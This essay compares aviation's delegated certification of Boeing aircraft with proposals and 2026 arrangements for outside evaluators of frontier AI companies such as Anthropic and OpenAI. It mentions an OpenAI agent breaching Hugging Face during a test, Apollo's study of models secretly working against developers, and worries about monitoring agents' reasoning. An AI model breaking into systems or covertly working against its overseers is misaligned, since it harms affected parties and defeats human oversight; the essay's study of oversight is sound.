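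Of the American proposals, this one comes close to an aircraft certificate, but a staff shortage would not delay a model as it delays an aircraft, because the developer could release the model if the NSA didn't finish its review in time. The review would also focus on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it could miss dangers from how a company trains and uses its models internally.

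Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, proposes a stricter scheme in which AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every ten years. The government would test high-risk systems in its own isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a precedent for keeping government inspectors at a company full-time. Its resident inspectors work at the power plants it regulates and see them every day, but they are employed by the commission. It limits how long each inspector can stay at one site so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff. However, reactors change slowly and operate under detailed technical rules. An inspector at an AI company would have to judge systems that change every few months, without settled standards to apply.

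The power to shut down an AI system is of little use if officials learn of the danger late or never. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. The bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But in July 2026, an OpenAI agent breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an incident that began inside a test of an unreleased model. The breach was disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill. A reviewer stationed at the company might have noticed it before an incident report would have reached Washington.

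Leicht wants a permanent presence of this kind, but staffed by an outside organisation rather than by government employees. A few of its people would work inside each leading company, read its internal messages and logs, talk to executives and report to the government. He thinks the government lacks the talent, and that any agency that built up expertise might lose responsibility for AI to a rival. He also thinks safety researchers would speak less freely in front of NSA staff than in front of evaluators they already know. Finally, he objects on political grounds to officials taking part in the daily business of private companies, and sees third parties as a buffer.

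Leicht's evaluators would have no authority of their own. They would investigate what the government asked them to, and officials would decide whether to act. He would start without a new law, relying on the companies' reluctance to refuse a White House request. He admits that this is an "objectionable state of affairs". The evaluators' access would also depend on the interest of whoever holds office, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a legal right to access.

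### Clients who choose and pay their reviewer

Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms that issued mortgage-backed securities paid agencies to rate them, and could try another agency if they disliked one's view. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed in value. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) call this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. They were responding to a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body that would test models before release. Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent similar conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors.

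The objection applies with more force to ODA unit members, who have only one employer, than to auditors, who may have other clients if they lose one. But a verifier with only one client would be nearly as dependent as an employee. If only five developers need an IVO, even a verifier that works for all of them would risk about a fifth of its verification income by offending one.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer. People who moved between the industry and auditing would have to wait before starting the new job. Another body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the accountants who audit listed companies. Nguyen and colleagues would also stop AI companies from funding the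 work of defining what "safe" means, though companies could pay for shared testing tools. Any funding agreement would also guarantee access to models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

These measures would reduce the pressure on a reviewer, but taking the choice of reviewer away from the client would address its cause. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing audit firms from a pool according to their expertise. A two-year trial by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for changing both how auditors are appointed and how they are paid. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the trial, some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor who was paid from a central fund and subject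 to spot checks. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

Measuring smoke from a chimney is easier than judging the safety of an AI model, and spot checks work best when there is a correct reading to compare against. The trial is still the strongest evidence here that auditors' reports depend on who hires them. Congress could apply this finding to the FRONTIER Act by having the Commerce Department assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a levy on the industry. The bill already charges developers fees to cover the cost of their registration, so charging them for oversight would not be new.

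### Too few qualified outsiders

Independent review requires expertise in testing frontier models, which Nguyen and colleagues say has increasingly gathered inside private companies. Leicht, who wants outside evaluators to take on the work, concedes that they do not yet form a real ecosystem. He thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research some way behind, and that it is unreasonable to depend on one group. CAISI's capacity is also limited. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until at least a year after the government has licensed one with room for a client, which means the review would never begin if no such body appeared.

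Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. If the government hired 300 and divided them evenly among six companies, each company would have 50 reviewers, close to the 53 people in the FAA's Boeing office in October 2021. But that office could leave much of the detailed checking to Boeing's unit members. Fifty reviewers with no designees could examine a developer's most important safety claims, but probably not all of its testing.

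Because there are few AI companies, reviewing them independently is more manageable than certifying every aircraft part. Leicht argues that official recognition might also help recruit reviewers, because researchers who now join a company's safety team to have influence could have it elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, and rules to stop people from using evaluation work as a route to a job at a developer. None of these measures would produce many experienced reviewers within a year. Until there are enough, a strict ban on recent industry employees would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

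### Less knowledge than insiders have

Outsiders also start with less knowledge of the system than a developer's own researchers, and may not know what to ask for. But insiders' knowledge helps a regulator only if they pass it on, and Boeing's unit members did not pass on their doubts about MCAS. An outsider who knew less but had a direct duty to report could have been more useful to the FAA.

That depends on the outsider getting good information, and Boeing deceived the FAA's independent training board. A right to interview staff and inspect systems, as in the FRONTIER Act, would make such deceit harder, since the reviewer could check the company's account against its records. An auditor who relied on a prepared summary could be misled in much the same way as the board was.

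Wider access creates a security risk. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an organisation with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A reviewer who already works for the developer adds little to this risk. Outside reviewers can reduce it by reading sensitive material on the company's premises, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. But such precautions also let a company slow down a review it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit such delays by requiring security rules for IVOs to be reasonable and narrow.

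The table compares the aviation system with two proposals for AI, the FRONTIER Act's licensed bodies and the American AI Security Act's government reviewers.

| | ODA unit members | Licensed private bodies | Government reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The manufacturer | The IVO, which the developer hires | The federal government |
| Appointment | The manufacturer selects them, subject to any required FAA review or approval | The Commerce Department licenses the IVO and the developer chooses it | The NSA assigns its own staff |
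| Duty | To act for the FAA when making findings | To assess the developer's safeguards and report to the government and the developer at the same time | To assess national security risks and recommend changes |
| Power to block | Can refuse a compliance finding; the FAA decides on the type certificate | None; must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the review runs past its deadline |

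## Whether a reviewer inside the company can report against it

Supporters of delegation expect an engineer on a manufacturer's payroll to refuse a bad design when the law requires it, while supporters of independent or government review think that whoever controls a reviewer's job will eventually influence the reviewer's reports. Aviation offers some evidence, but the best test comes from pollution auditors in India. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, and the terms show how much a company can still control when it does not employ the reviewer.

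### Pressure on Boeing's unit members

In 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA, and about 500 took part. According to the House committee's report, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences if they reported it.

The survey recorded perceptions of pressure, so it cannot show how many findings changed because of it. An engineer may feel pressed by a deadline and still refuse to sign. The true share could also be lower than 39 per cent, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey, or higher, because the employer was asking and people who distrust their employer may give reassuring answers.

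For a regulator, the 29 per cent is the more worrying figure. The FAA learns about pressure mainly from the people who experience it. If the most worried of them keep quiet, a low number of complaints could mean either that a company treats its unit members well or that it frightens them.

The FAA's 2019 survey of its own safety staff showed that government employees can be afraid too. The two surveys used different questions, so their results don't show which workforce was more afraid.

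The FAA has also acted on specific complaints. In August 2020 it proposed fines of about $1.25 million in two cases over events at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. It alleged in one that managers outside the ODA unit had directly supervised unit members, and in the other that Boeing had put undue pressure on unit members over the inspection of a finished aircraft. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle both cases. Pressure over a safety assessment would be harder to prove than pressure over factory work, because a unit member who doubts an assessment has less evidence to show than an inspector who finds a missing part.

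In the same month, the Inspector General concluded that the structure and processes of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its unit members were independent enough. Later that year, the FAA interviewed 32 of them, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. With so small a sample, the true share could be from about 18 to 52 per cent. That range is too wide to tell whether conditions had improved since 2016, but the problem is unlikely to have gone away.

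The apparent silence of at least four unit members about the alarming simulator test of MCAS is evidence of what they did, as opposed to what they felt. If each had had an even and independent chance of speaking up, the probability that all four would stay silent was

0.5⁴ = 0.0625,

or one in sixteen. It is more likely that each had a much smaller chance of reporting, or that they took their cue from the same colleagues. Having several reviewers adds little protection if they all work in the same office and hear the same reassurances.

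Investigators examined MCAS because it had caused two crashes. Nobody holds an inquiry when a unit member objects and the company fixes the design. So the case shows that several qualified people can fail to report a serious hazard, but not how often they do.

### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

To find out whether a reviewer's dependence changes the findings, a researcher would have to vary only that dependence. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did almost exactly this in the Gujarat trial described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

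An experiment covered 473 factories that normally chose and paid their own auditors. About half, chosen at random, were instead assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the sites, and in the second year an auditor's pay depended partly on how accurate the readings had been.

The repeat measurements also showed that 59 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, whereas auditors working under the usual rules had reported only 7 per cent.

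Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the new rules gave them more reason to be accurate. Differences in honesty between auditors therefore can't easily explain the result.

The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions varied between factories), with the largest cuts at those that had polluted most. They had a reason to clean up because honest reports reached a regulator that could punish them.

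The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. If the threat of a repeat measurement produced most of it, a regulator could leave the appointment process unchanged and check more often.

An ODA lacks most of the Gujarat audit reforms, since the manufacturer picks, pays and promotes the unit's members. The FAA's sampling of the unit's work is the closest equivalent to a repeat measurement, but a judgement such as "pilots will react within four seconds" isn't based on an instrument reading that the FAA could check.

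Congress could have the FAA pay unit members from a charge on manufacturers, which would copy one feature of the trial, but the engineers would still be Boeing employees with careers at Boeing. Auditors under Gujarat's old system had more freedom than unit members do, because an auditor who lost one factory could look for another client, yet most of them still reported what the factory wanted. The trial is strong evidence against assuming that professional duty alone will overcome dependence on a client.

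### Anthropic's pledge and its first evaluator

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever its competitors did.

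Six days later the company named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), describes evaluators who can watch models during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. An evaluator with that access at Boeing could have learned of the low-speed redesign of MCAS when managers approved it.

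However, Accenture has reasons to be lenient. Anthropic pays it directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two were already business partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint group to help large organisations adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A damning report on Claude's safety would hurt a product that Accenture earns money from installing.

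On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, the letter's minimum conditions are that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture's work with Claude is hard to reconcile with the limit on other business. A flat fee would meet the payment condition, but Anthropic could still decline to renew the contract after an unwelcome report.

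Anthropic has acknowledged part of this. It wrote that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as it did in the Gujarat trial, but argues that the work is too urgent to wait for that. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them. That much spending could quickly relieve the shortage of evaluators, but it would also create a large group of reviewers whose jobs depend on AI companies' goodwill.

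By contrast, METR, a nonprofit, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept free access and tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. In September it was discussing taking part in Anthropic's embedded evaluation at its own expense. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know each other, so a ban on every personal connection would leave very few evaluators.

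### What redaction costs the reader

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows what an unpaid reviewer with deep access can do. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company let them interview staff and gave them internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the work as separate from the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised.

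METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. Both estimates were very uncertain.

The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the report. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on material that Anthropic had removed, according to the German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic deleted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and that METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

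Readers lose the most to redaction where the report deals with the future. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to Anthropic's continued progress over the next twelve months, but it wrote that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment and that it had no confidence in this conclusion. An outside expert would want to examine the analysis and try to settle the matter, but Anthropic had redacted it, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers can tell that METR was unsure but have little means of judging in which direction it was likely to be wrong.

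Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team also disagreed on some points and that the redactions limited how precisely it could present its estimates. When specialists disagree about the same data, publishing the data lets other specialists find the mistake. Redacting the report removes that benefit, even if every sentence left in it is true.

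McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. Under any system of review, this is a serious argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but it gives no reason to keep it from a government office that can hold secrets. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier's report would go to such an office.

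METR's conclusion was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would welcome the news that its research was moving twice as fast. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. So the report does not show what would happen if Anthropic strongly disputed an evaluator's conclusion.

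Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its published safety rules), the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As an outsider with her own employer, she could say this publicly in the same week.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers depend on insiders to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. At least two had helped investigate how the company's agents came to break into Hugging Face in July. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal records for the same investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company.

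Korbak wrote that the one reason OpenAI gave for firing him, verbally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed in full. He believed he was really fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

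OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In its first statement, which Mowshowitz quotes from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". In a second statement on 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They did not explain the breach, and said that they generally keep employment matters private.

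The researchers replied in an open letter that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good legal reasons to withhold the details. But because OpenAI has withheld them, its remaining employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired. The letter expressed the fear that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. Employees could become afraid even if OpenAI had every right to fire all three, because they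 will respond to what they believe happened.

The law only partly protects reviewers who report against their own company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. It does not protect staff who report to private evaluators such as METR.

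The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with outside evaluators, but it did not. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was completing contracts with several of them, and those it named five weeks later included METR.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them.

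OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but has no legal force. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

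OpenAI offers the evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Access varies by evaluator. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

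Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one internal model. They can also read selected safety tests, records of earlier runs and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

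METR's agreement sounds broader in one way, because METR would choose its own priorities while studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to treat the article's tone with caution, but OpenAI stated this limit in its own announcement.

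OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's published terms for the pilot include no cooling-off period like the one Brundage and colleagues propose. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After the October dismissals, employees have an obvious reason not to approach an evaluator with bad news.

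Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The MAX investigations show why this is a serious gap. House staff learned from the minutes of an internal meeting why Boeing had played down the novelty of MCAS. An evaluator limited to selected documents would probably not have seen those minutes.

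**Attestation.** Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can look for the gap in the records it has access to. If those records do not cover that week, Apollo must ask OpenAI for an attestation, which OpenAI may decline to give. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report that the system was off. The rule has a fair purpose, since engineers can be mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether some true statements reach the public.

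**Redaction and disputes.** Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence. Both may disclose how redactions affected their findings. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model deceived its users, it could include this in the complete report it will give to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. The public would not find out until OpenAI released the model or chose to disclose the problem. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee.

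The committee is more independent than a project manager, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. No government agency automatically receives the unredacted report.

Goodfire's findings, by contrast, will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug and improve training, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not designed to produce a report against the company.

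OpenAI has responded to critics that embedded evaluation is new and has no standards yet. A spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

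Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and workspace. But the details of the next assessment are unsettled, and OpenAI can decide how much access to offer. Even an unpaid evaluator can still have a strong incentive to keep being invited back.

### Reviewers without public authority

A unit member's compliance finding legally counts as the FAA's own, and federal law forbids the company to interfere with it. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI hold no public authority, so the developer may release a model even if Apollo or Accenture concludes that it is dangerous. The evaluators' rights come from a contract with the company they are reviewing, and they have to leave when it ends.

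Unit members do not normally publish anything, so their disagreements with a manufacturer stay between the company and the FAA unless an accident or a congressional inquiry reveals them. METR and Transluce, by contrast, can publish their conclusions, even when they have to leave out the evidence. Their reviewers also work for employers outside the company, so a critical report need not end anyone's career.

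| | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor in the Gujarat trial | Random assignment | A central pool | The state regulator | The regulator can penalise the factory |
| ODA unit member | The manufacturer, subject to any required FAA review or approval | The manufacturer | The FAA, which can inspect the unit's records | The finding counts as the FAA's own |
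| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with investment by Accenture | No reporting standard as of September 2026 | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI agrees to the pilot and approves the staff | Transluce, with computing and workspace from OpenAI | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board; the public gets a version open to redaction | None |

These evaluators' main power is publicity, so their right to describe what a company refused them matters a great deal. Transluce has promised to list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Boeing's unit members left no comparable public record of what they asked for and didn't get. After 346 people died, investigators had to reconstruct those requests from internal documents.

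## Whether the reforms since 2020 repaired delegation

In December 2020, twenty-one months after the second 737 MAX crash, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*, the Act kept the basic framework of delegation and tried to strengthen parts of it.

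Supporters and critics of delegation disagree about whether the reforms could be enough. If certification of the MAX failed because the FAA knew too little and Boeing's unit members had no easy way to tell it more, better rules should fix the problem. But if it failed because those members worked for Boeing, rules that leave them on Boeing's payroll should help much less.

### What Congress changed

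Since 1 January 2022, companies that design aircraft, engines, propellers or appliances have needed the FAA's approval for each new unit member. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* gives the agency 30 days to accept or reject a candidate. The FAA must consider the person's technical skill, enforcement record and "good moral character". It may not delegate this decision to the company, although it had expected to do so with experienced companies when it created the ODA in 2005. The FAA also had to check the qualifications of existing unit members at airliner manufacturers.

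A company with a safety management system and procedures that satisfy the FAA may let a candidate start work while the agency considers the application. If the FAA then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision the person made in the meantime.

The FAA's 30-day check of an application deals with the complaint that Boeing was appointing people who lacked expertise. It would probably have done little about MCAS, because the unit members who asked about the single sensor and the repeated activation were skilled enough to see the danger. It also doesn't give the FAA the long acquaintance with individual engineers that Downer thought a regulator needs. The company still picks the candidates and decides their pay.

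The Act prohibited supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a unit member's delegated work. Violators can face civil penalties. The FAA's *National Policy Regarding Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference With Unit Members* proposed adding guidance on interference to the agency's existing order. Such a ban works best against open threats. If a unit member refuses to make a finding in March and gets a poor pay rise in December, it is hard to prove that the refusal was the reason.

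Boeing once required members of its ODA unit to ask permission before contacting the FAA. The U.S. Code's *Organization designation authorizations* now bars both the company and the FAA from prohibiting such conversations. The FAA must also assign advisers to the unit members who make compliance findings at manufacturers of large airliners and their engines. The advisers communicate regularly with these members and monitor their work, much as FAA engineers did before the ODA system.

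This provision addresses the silence over MCAS more directly, but it needs staff. In October 2021 the FAA's Boeing office had 31 engineers, while Boeing's unit had recently included about 1,000 engineering members. If the FAA engineers split the work equally, each would advise about 32 people. Spending an hour a month with each person would take roughly a fifth of an FAA engineer's working time.

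Congress authorised $27 million a year for fiscal years 2021 to 2023 to recruit and keep engineers and other specialists at the FAA (in the section of the Act after *Expert Review of Organization Designation Authorizations for Transport Airplanes*). An authorisation permits later spending but does not itself provide the money. By fiscal year 2025, the FAA was again losing more safety engineers than it hired.

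Section 44702(d) lets the FAA delegate findings on critical design features once it has validated the assumptions about human behaviour. The Eno Center for Transportation overstates this part of the Act by summarising it as a ban on delegating the certification of any "novel or unusual design feature" of a critical component.

Even so, the rule would have covered MCAS, because Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "hazardous", which is severe enough for the rule to apply. Before delegating the safety assessment, the FAA would have had to ask for evidence that pilots would respond in four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later found no study that supported this assumption. The rule is weak because it depends on the hazard rating, and the FAA still learns about new features mainly from the manufacturer. If the company wrongly rates a failure as minor, the agency may not realise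 that the rule applies.

Applicants for an airliner's type certificate must now tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew. They must explain what the system does and how it can fail, and report any later change that would materially alter what they submitted. MCAS fits this description closely, and the duty to report changes would have applied to its low-speed redesign. Boeing told the House committee that it had no obligation to share the result of its 2012 simulator test, a claim that would be much harder to make today.

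The FAA can also convene a technical advisory board, a panel of specialists from outside the project, as it did for the redesigned 737 MAX. Such a board can challenge assumptions that the project's staff no longer notice, but it too depends on what the manufacturer discloses.

The Act's disclosure duties repaired certification in general as much as delegation. They would be just as useful if government engineers made all the findings, since the FAA's own training board was misled about MCAS too.

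### The expert panel of 2024

The Act also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its ODA unit. Congress wanted the panel to start within 30 days, but it first met in March 2023, more than two years late. The law specified 24 members from NASA, the FAA, labour unions, airlines and other ODA holders, along with independent engineers and a lawyer. A finding needed the support of 10 members, and a recommendation needed 18.

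The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out on 26 February 2024. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions, and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA for at least an hour each.

The panel concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its ODA from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom unit members could consult.

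Managers could still punish a unit member through salary decisions or the rankings that set the order of furloughs. Some members said their bosses had treated them differently or given them new assignments they hadn't asked for after concerns about interference came up. The company supervisor who influenced a member's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of the member's work for the FAA. Under the reorganisation, some engineers had barely spoken to their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones.

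Employees in general had reasons to hesitate before reporting a safety problem. Managers who set salaries might also have to investigate reports from within their own chain of command. Many employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the online reporting system Boeing launched in 2019, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these reports systematically. When it asked Boeing for measurements showing whether the reforms to the ODA unit were working, the company provided none.

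The panel's evidence has limits. The panel did not publish how many unit members described retaliation, so nobody can compare its interviews with Boeing's 2016 survey. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. On the other hand, unions representing Boeing's engineers and assembly workers had seats on the panel and may have welcomed criticism of management. They could not have passed a recommendation alone, because that required three-quarters of the members.

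The panel also doubted that the FAA could effectively oversee Boeing's safety management system, and heard that the agency, like Boeing, was struggling to keep experienced people who worked on the ODA. FAA staff described cases in which the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the company's unit members, without consulting either. The dispute over the 787's battery had followed a similar course. A law that protects unit members from their employer does not prevent this, because the people overruling them work for the regulator.

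Another finding suggests that direct contact had improved. FAA staff and unit members had a "good, familiar working relationship", and the FAA had begun asking members about matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers. The panel told the agency to stop pressing them for this information. It is reasonable to protect engineers from having to inform on their employer, but in the case of MCAS, the FAA would have benefited from unit members who told it more than their duties required.

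The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. It recommended that Boeing make its investigations of safety reports independent enough for employees to trust them, and consider removing company supervisors from the audits of unit members. It also recommended that FAA managers consult their oversight team before settling a disputed point with the company. In September 2024 the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

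None of the panel's 53 recommendations would end the company's control over unit members' pay or promotion. The panel recognized that the company could use salary to retaliate, and it recommended better ways to report retaliation. That may be as much as anyone can do while the reviewers remain Boeing employees. Congress opened a line of communication to the FAA by statute, and the panel's interviews suggest that people were using it. After several years of reform, unit members depended less on their employer but still depended on it to some extent.

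### The door plug accident

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The plug filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it for a repair, and the aircraft left without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

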